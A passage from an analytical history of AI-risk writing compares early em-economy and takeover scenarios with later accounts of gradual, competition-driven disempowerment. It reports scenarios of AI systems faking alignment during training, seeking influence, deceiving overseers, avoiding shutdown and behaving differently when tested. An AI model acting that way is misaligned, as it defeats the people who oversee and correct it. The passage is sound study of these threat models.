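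Even if Shulman and Salamon were right that the interval would be short in calendar time, it could still contain a great deal of competition. Salamon pointed out that if a project had a four-year lead and its ems ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. But if rival groups of ems ran at that speed, they would also experience four years of competition as 4,000. In the earlier illustration, full-time workers with a 1 per cent advantage needed 924 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99. Ems running at the same speed and copying themselves once per subjective week would go through 924 generations in less than seven calendar days.

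New copies need hardware, so the population could not grow at that rate for long, but copies can replace one another on the same machines. A transition that seems brief to a biological human could therefore be long enough to change what ems value. These writers expected the multipolar period to be short, which explains why they moved on to what came after it but is a poor reason to think that nothing important would happen during it.

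### How the slow catastrophe became an argument for takeover

Some of the writers who concentrated on takeover were also the most frightened of unrestrained competition. In his comments on "Emulations Go Foom", Shulman described a project run by social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians who knew that if they failed, the likely result was Hanson's em economy and the burning of the cosmic commons. Their ems would stay united because they understood that defecting would lead to what he called "the apocalyptic competitive scenario".

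In this argument, the slow catastrophe gives a well-intentioned group a reason to seize control before competition gets under way. Shulman himself preferred treaties backed by inspection, but his reasoning shows how someone could take value erosion very seriously and still spend all their time on the first powerful project. If a friendly singleton would end both value erosion and AI accidents, their task is to make sure the right singleton forms.

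The same priorities appear just after this period. Dewey (2015) asks how the world could end the danger of a fast takeoff, given that many projects might be unable or unwilling to control their AIs. He finds four kinds of strategy that might work: international coordination, an AI that acts on its own authority, a project that uses AI to gain the necessary power, and some other decisive technological advantage. The last three could put one agent or project far ahead of everyone else, the same situation that made a fast takeoff dangerous.

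### Racing for a single prize

These authors usually described competition as a race that somebody wins. Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone slow down and make ems safe, but each does better by taking huge risks, whatever the other does, because the prize for coming first is so large. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China would not bother to race, but doubted humanity would be so lucky.

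Chalmers heard similar reasoning at West Point, where he asked whether the American government might prevent the creation of AI that surpasses humans. The consensus among the cadets and staff was that it would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create such AI first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the best-known formal treatment. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take, though care slows it down. The first team to finish wins, and its level of care determines the chance of disaster. The danger can rise when more teams enter or when the teams are more hostile to each other. More surprisingly, it also rises when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that can see a close rival has a stronger reason to cut corners.

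Sotala's blog, xuenay (2016), describes the same pressure. If whoever first deploys the most effective AI can dominate the rest, the most careful developers may never get to deploy theirs.

A race of this kind and an em labour market both punish people for protecting something they value. Participants in the race sacrifice safety once, and the pressure ends if the winner's AI turns out to be safe. In an em economy, the pressure on workers continues because their rivals soon match each sacrifice. A model in which the first AI determines the outcome cannot represent this continuing pressure with any inputs. It was a reasonable model for people who already expected a winner, but using it would not have given them any reason to change their minds.

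### Did the link with emulation count against them?

Yudkowsky gave em economies little weight because he did not expect ems to come first. In his 2008 chapter he compared uploading and then upgrading a person to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which might be possible but would be harder than building the aircraft. He thought that by the time anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron, they would have far more computing power than AI requires and probably a much better understanding of how brains work. Somebody would already have used that knowledge to build an AI.

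He also did not regard ems as the same kind of problem. In the debate he placed them in "the modified-human family", with ordinary human feelings and a tendency to resent exploitation. He thought it mattered little that they would run on silicon rather than carbon, and that their society would be like human society, only faster.

Chalmers also thought that AI based on human brains might carry smaller risks, because it would probably inherit human values, whose imperfections we at least understand. This argument is more reassuring about the first emulated mind than about the billionth, if employers have chosen which minds to copy.

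Readers who shared Yudkowsky's forecast would have thought the most detailed slow scenarios described a technology that would arrive too late. But little in the underlying arguments required emulation. Hanson's growth model needs only machines that can replace workers, and by 2014 Bostrom thought an economy without consciousness was most likely to come from AI not copied from a brain. The association with emulation still made the scenarios easier to dismiss.

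### The expert who was not alarmed

Hanson had described multipolar futures in more detail than anyone else, but he did not regard them as catastrophes. Readers who consulted his work for information on em wages also found his argument that poor ems could be glad to be alive.

His advice on safety differed accordingly. Chalmers cites him for the view that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replies that an AI much more powerful than us would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

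Hanson forecast slow scenarios without alarm. His attitude may have affected how newcomers first met the subject, but it can't explain the choices of colleagues who disagreed with him. Bostrom had warned about these scenarios in 2004, and Yudkowsky and Shulman were also very alarmed. They knew Hanson's work and rejected his evaluation of it, but still wrote mostly about takeover.

### A task for a small team

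Yudkowsky sorted responses to AI risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one determined group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone. He thought speeding up a good technology was usually a local task, slowing down a bad one was a difficult majoritarian task, and stopping one altogether tended to require unanimity, which he considered impossible.

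He openly preferred an approach that did not require global political change, writing that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than bringing about such a change. He advised people not to attempt a mass movement unless they were ready to devote their whole lives to it, and added that one life would not be enough.

The sudden-takeover scenario suits a local strategy. If the first powerful AI decides everything, somebody has to get its design right once, in one place. This is extremely difficult, but a small organisation can start work on it. Value erosion is at the other end of Yudkowsky's scale. A single lineage that copies itself without restraint may be enough to push everyone else towards subsistence, so a remedy has to bind nearly everyone. Yudkowsky used a pack of cards to explain why restraint by some developers would not stop others from building a superintelligence.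 Anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn over the ace of clubs. Similarly, if a society waits to see whether anyone will copy themselves without limit, someone eventually will.

The field's main research organisation, the Singularity Institute, had also defined its purpose around one scenario. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as making a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion less likely. The institute's staff had little reason to spend its money on population policy for digital minds, even if they thought the subject important.

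Chalmers makes a similar choice for philosophical reasons. He considers which constraints would be beneficial in principle, such as giving an AI particular values or keeping it inside a simulated world, but leaves open how anyone would impose them on competitors. Brundage sees the result of such choices in Bostrom's book, which he finds much stronger on designing safe AI than on institutions. For example, Bostrom recommends collaboration between projects but does not explain how to get rival companies to invest in one another.

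### Weighing the explanations

Several later critics argued that the classic case depended on the sudden jump. Ben Garfinkel raised doubts about this premise in a 2018 talk, *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, and returned to them in interviews. Tom Adamczewski's *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019) traced how the arguments had changed and found that newer ones often did not depend on a sudden jump. The same year, Richard Ngo's *Disentangling Arguments for the Importance of AI Safety* separated several lines of reasoning that people had been treating as one.

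These critics were judging whether the arguments worked, not investigating why their authors chose them. But their criticisms fit what the authors wrote at the time. Yudkowsky said that sharp jumps were the most likely outcome, and Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable. For these two writers, the best-documented explanation is that they expected a fast takeoff. That expectation accounts for most of the imbalance in *Superintelligence*, and the belief that any multipolar period would be short largely follows from it.

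Chalmers's argument did not depend on a fast takeoff. He allowed for decades between human-level AI and AI that slightly surpasses the best humans, and decades more before superintelligence. That would be a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition, with plenty of time for firms and states to compete. Yet Chalmers also devoted his discussion of safety to the values and confinement of AI systems. Something besides speed must have drawn him to those questions. The most likely reason is that a philosopher or a programmer could make progress on them alone.

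That second explanation rests on less direct evidence. Yudkowsky openly preferred local strategies, but nobody seems to have written that they were leaving value erosion aside because they had no idea what to do about it. Still, the explanation accounts better than its rivals for what happened after Bostrom's 2004 paper proposed a worldwide tax as a remedy for value erosion. Ten years later, hardly anyone had taken up the tax, and Bostrom devoted 93 pages to how to control a machine and choose its goals.

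## How do the scenarios compare with later accounts and with AI today?

After 2014, researchers who feared a slow catastrophe mostly wrote about companies, governments and trained AI systems instead of ems, and they placed the danger in the coming decades rather than the distant future. Four accounts published between 2019 and 2025 keep the idea that competition could ruin the future without anyone planning it, but they differ over what the competition rewards.

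### Goals that are easy to measure

In 2014 Paul Christiano doubted that a small team could outcompete the whole world. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described how AI could go badly wrong even if no small team did this.

Machine learning finds what works by trial and error, so it works best for goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier for a campaign to check whether it has persuaded a voter than whether it has helped her work out what is true. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it has prevented.

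Christiano expects measurable goals to diverge from what people want as AI gets better at pursuing them. An automated police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing that the money is changing the world. For a while, people could notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the corrections would become too complicated for people to work out, and they would have to rely on AI systems that also pursue measurable goals. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

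Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", alluding to the same line of Eliot's that Bostrom had used. But in Bostrom's scenario agents with human values lose ground to agents without them, while in Christiano's people keep their values and lose the ability to act on them. Christiano also attributes the outcome to a failure of intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Value erosion could continue even if every AI system tried to do what its operators wanted.

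### What training and markets reward

Christiano's essay has a second, more violent ending. Developers train AI by searching through huge numbers of ways of thinking and keeping those that perform well. An influence-seeking system would perform well, because good performance would get people to use it more widely. Christiano was unsure how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goal before they were sophisticated enough to fake it. If influence-seekers did spread, they would behave well until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing together.

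Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to the market. He imagines one company telling its AI agent not to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. The same pressure favours agents that deceive their overseers or make themselves hard to switch off. Hendrycks thinks AIs could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime.

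Of the four accounts, his is closest to Bostrom's 2004 paper. It also avoids a difficulty in the em version, where exact copies of scanned people provide little variation for selection to act on. AI models vary plenty, because developers constantly release new ones and customers adapt them to their own purposes.

Hendrycks's conclusion is less secure than his premises. He calls an AI "selfish" if its behaviour spreads it at others' expense, whatever its motives, so an AI that takes someone's job counts. Under such a wide definition, showing that selection favours selfish AIs is easy, but showing that they would be dangerous is much harder. Customers can also reward honesty by dropping an agent that lies to them. Hendrycks would cite Volkswagen in reply, which fitted cars with software that cut their emissions during official tests and let them pollute on the road. Customers and regulators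 can select for honesty only if they can tell how an AI behaves when nobody is testing it.

### Companies and states that can do without people

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) begins with software that helps managers run their companies so well that firms without it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, property and utilities, start trading mainly with one another, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. People enjoy cheap goods, so nobody can easily prove in court that the companies have done harm. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended for anyone to stop them. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until people can no longer survive.

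Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, firms automate engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one member away. Likewise, fixing or shutting down a single company would not stop the process.

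The story develops Alexander's idea of companies that trade only with each other, and it raises the same question about human shareholders. A fully automated company that did what its shareholders wanted could take part in this trade just as efficiently and pay them the profits. Critch's companies don't do this because training has given them goals that nobody fully understands, so his ending depends partly on badly aligned AI. Competition alone could still cause some of the damage, because each company's shareholders would get all of its profit from polluting the air but suffer only a small part of the harm.

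In a faster version, automated organisations transform the world economy in little more than a year. Some of them build factories that each produce five more factories a day until their materials run out. Without shortages, one factory would become more than two billion in twelve days. Three rival organisations avoid war by dividing up the Earth and the space above it, then fill their shares as fast as they can in case war comes later. This is another case of unlimited copying, with factories instead of ems, and the treaty does not slow it.

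*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. It claims that institutions have served people largely because they needed them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also be less accountable, and its automated police would not refuse orders. Harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do, but AI systems could sustain such ideologies without human followers.

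Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people have money to spend, but they come to rely on the government just as it stops needing them.

### The same competition with different losers

None of the four accounts recommends a singleton, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each one works.

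| Account | Who competes | What wins | How fast | Who loses | Would a singleton cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em scenarios, 1994–2014 | Ems, their employers and their states | Cheap copying and constant work | Years for wages, possibly much longer for values | Human workers, then ems who value more than work | Yes, if it had good goals and lasted |
| Christiano | Companies, states and AI systems | Measurable results, then influence | Gradually, perhaps with a sudden collapse | Nearly everyone | Only if its own AI were aligned |
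| Critch | Automated companies and the countries that host them | Fast production | Years, or months in the fast version | All humans | It would end the rivalry but could still use up the Earth |
| Hendrycks | AI agents, and the firms and armies that use them | Selfish behaviour | Coming decades, with very short AI generations | Humans in general | It could, if its makers were trustworthy |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms, states and cultures | Independence from human labour | Gradually, without any jump in ability | Most people, perhaps everyone | Not if it no longer needed its citizens |

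All five worry, as Bostrom did about local powers, that whoever holds back alone will lose. Hendrycks gives a military example in which commanders think that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. If both sides reason this way, both take the risk, although each would prefer that neither did.

The later accounts drop brain scanning, the race to colonise space and, for the most part, the poverty of digital workers. The losers are therefore people alive today or their children, and the question of whether a poor em could be glad to exist no longer arises. The damage could also be less permanent, because most of the people in these stories would still object to what had happened to them. If they regained control in time, they would know what to restore, unlike a population whose values competition had already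 replaced.

Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, fits the newer accounts less well. It would have no rivals to fall behind, but Kulveit and colleagues fear institutions that no longer need people, and a world government could become such an institution. Hendrycks begins his paper with an optimistic story in which one trustworthy laboratory supplies nearly all the world's advanced AI, but he thinks this highly improbable. He prefers treaties, along with a coalition of AIs that would act against any member that tried to seize power. The coalition would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if its members turned on humanity together.

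### Would the people in charge lose power too?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, Davidson expects cheap copying to push those wages towards subsistence. An AI that earned a dollar might pay 99 cents of it to the owners of the computers it runs on. Davidson thus uses the old argument that digital workers would be poor as a reason to expect that human owners of capital would be rich.

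Davidson also doubts that the leaders of a few states and companies would compete until they lost everything. If their AIs were aligned, truthful assistants would warn them. Cooperation would also be easier to sustain because the leaders would be few and would meet repeatedly. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves every human without power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

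His economic argument relies on owners keeping their property. A person who loses their savings today can go back to work, but if human labour is worthless, someone whose property is seized might never recover. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. The British government still collects taxes in the King's name, although he does not decide how to spend them. But Charles I fought a war to keep his power and was beheaded, which suggests that rulers would notice and resist a similar loss. Davidson's objection seems strong against the claim that everyone would lose control, but people without capital or office would be powerless either way.

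The dispute over coordination is harder to settle. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors said that even perfectly aligned AI representatives might not solve coordination problems, and that the key question was whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. His example was an arms race between local powers with superb AI diplomats. The diplomats might reach a settlement or race to make binding commitments. If each side irrevocably committed to accepting no less than 60 per cent of a disputed territory, no division could satisfy both.

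Researchers discussed the same question at a workshop in July 2025, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to protect their citizens less. Liam Patell replied with a model in which states could settle into a pattern that preserved welfare, for instance when only two were competing. The United States and China might come close to meeting that condition, but it would no longer hold if several other powers had advanced AI. Duvenaud, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive.

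Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, where people gain an advantage by using AIs that partly pursue worthless projects of their own. To feel better about this, these people come to believe that the projects are worthwhile or that the long-term future doesn't matter. Those who object use less AI, so they lose influence. This scenario is the closest recent counterpart to value erosion because competition changes what people value as well as what they can do, though it doesn't require copying people.

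### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out the public. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People also react to what they expect. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of advanced AI could produce mass movements, new laws or violent conflict before the technology had displaced many workers. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

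This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. It does less damage to the claim about competition, because Christiano and Critch both include popular resistance and argue that countries that act on it will fall behind. To avoid that, resistance would have to spread across borders or change the rivals' incentives. It could also make things worse, as Hanson warned when he wrote that a total war exists once enough people believe in it. Jedlička argues that the future could branch in many directions, but he does not promise that they would be better.

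Davidson gives a more hopeful reason to expect a response. A slow problem would give people time to study it, and they would have powerful AI to help, so he suggests leaving much of the work until later. Bostrom had feared in 2002 that the chance to prevent a whimper might pass long before its worst effects appeared. Who is right depends on whether people can recognise the early stages.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that humans will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If working with AI skewed the values in a team's output, and the team was more efficient, important work could drift away from human values. Unemployment figures would not reveal this drift, because people would still hold all the jobs.

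### Copyable workers without brain scans

The em scenarios assumed that the first workers anyone could copy cheaply would be emulations of scanned human brains. Language models came first. A company can run a thousand copies of a model if it has enough computers, and it doesn't need consent from anyone whose brain was scanned.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. That means it halves at least every six months, whereas computer prices in Hanson's growth model halved every two years. In the earlier illustration, an em's annual cost fell from $800,000 to $50,000 in eight years. At the newer rate, that fall would take two years. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, if the trend lasted that long.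 Feats that could become cheap include a recent port of a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks and the production of hundreds of mathematical papers in one batch.

This strongly supports one premise of the subsistence-wage argument, that skilled mental work can become cheap to copy. It supports the conclusion much more weakly, because the estimate holds ability constant. The best models may need far more computing power, and developers may use new computers for research instead of selling cheap labour. Genewein and colleagues also expect that some tasks may still need people and become bottlenecks, which would keep human wages rising in Hanson's model.

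The scenario of billions of digital minds living in poverty also has no clear counterpart today. An em lawyer would have to live on a fee that competition had driven down to the cost of computing, whereas a language model is paid nothing and its owner keeps whatever is left after computing costs. A counterpart could emerge if AI systems acquired property, or if they turned out to have welfare that poor conditions could harm.

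### How close together are the competitors?

Hanson expected competition to make companies pass falling costs on to customers, and this seems to be happening with language models. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of the price of a given level of performance. Since 2023, prices have fallen five- to tenfold a year in one study and about thirteenfold in the other. Both rates are faster than the fourfold fall in computing costs, partly because developers compete on price.

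This is good evidence that a developer cannot charge what it likes for an ability that others also offer. Genewein and colleagues think customers will probably be able to switch easily between suppliers of the mental work that current AI can do. A government that wanted to protect human workers by keeping AI expensive would have to restrain all those suppliers.

The evidence for a multipolar outcome is only moderate. Jedlička writes that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, while China's government puts vast resources into its own research, partly for military purposes. So several rivals are competing, but there are few enough of them to give some support to Davidson's hope that they could coordinate.

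Falling prices are also weak evidence of who would win a race to much stronger AI. Customers can compare only the models on sale, and in a fast takeoff even a small lead could be decisive. Christiano allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that in a fast enough takeoff the failures he described would happen within an AI lab instead of across the world.

### How much of AI research can AI do?

A sudden takeover becomes more likely if AI can do most of the work of improving AI, and it already does some. Genewein and colleagues credit AI with faster ways to multiply matrices (the main calculation in a neural network) and better circuits for production computer chips. They also think it plausible that AI is already helping create better training data for its successors.

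These examples are good evidence that the feedback Yudkowsky and Shulman described can start without em researchers. They are weak evidence for a fast takeoff, because each covers only a small part of AI research, and the effect would probably be largest if AI could do all of it.

Genewein and colleagues explain why the same growth in compute could lead to very different speeds of AI progress. They estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with gains in efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, AI improves by one step a year, but if ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows tenfold a year. Self-improvement could also increase the growth rate. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into two years. Real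 systems run into limits before that, but Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where the limits are for AI research, because its automation has only just begun. A fast takeoff and a long period of competition therefore both remain possible.

### Jobs and wages so far

Labour's share of American output has stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. This is strong evidence that earlier machines did not make people redundant, but weak evidence about AI, just as demand for horses before the petrol engine was a poor guide to demand after it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work, but AI may compete with them at nearly all mental work.

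Healthy wages would not rule out a later wage collapse. In Hanson's model, wages rise until machine workers become cheap enough to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simplified projection, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise, then collapse before automation is complete.

A drop in training might give an earlier warning than a drop in pay. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to take over, even before it can do the work. Fewer people would then have those skills, which would make employers more dependent on AI.

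In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while AI directs a growing part of the economy. Wages and training would not necessarily reveal this. To detect it, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.
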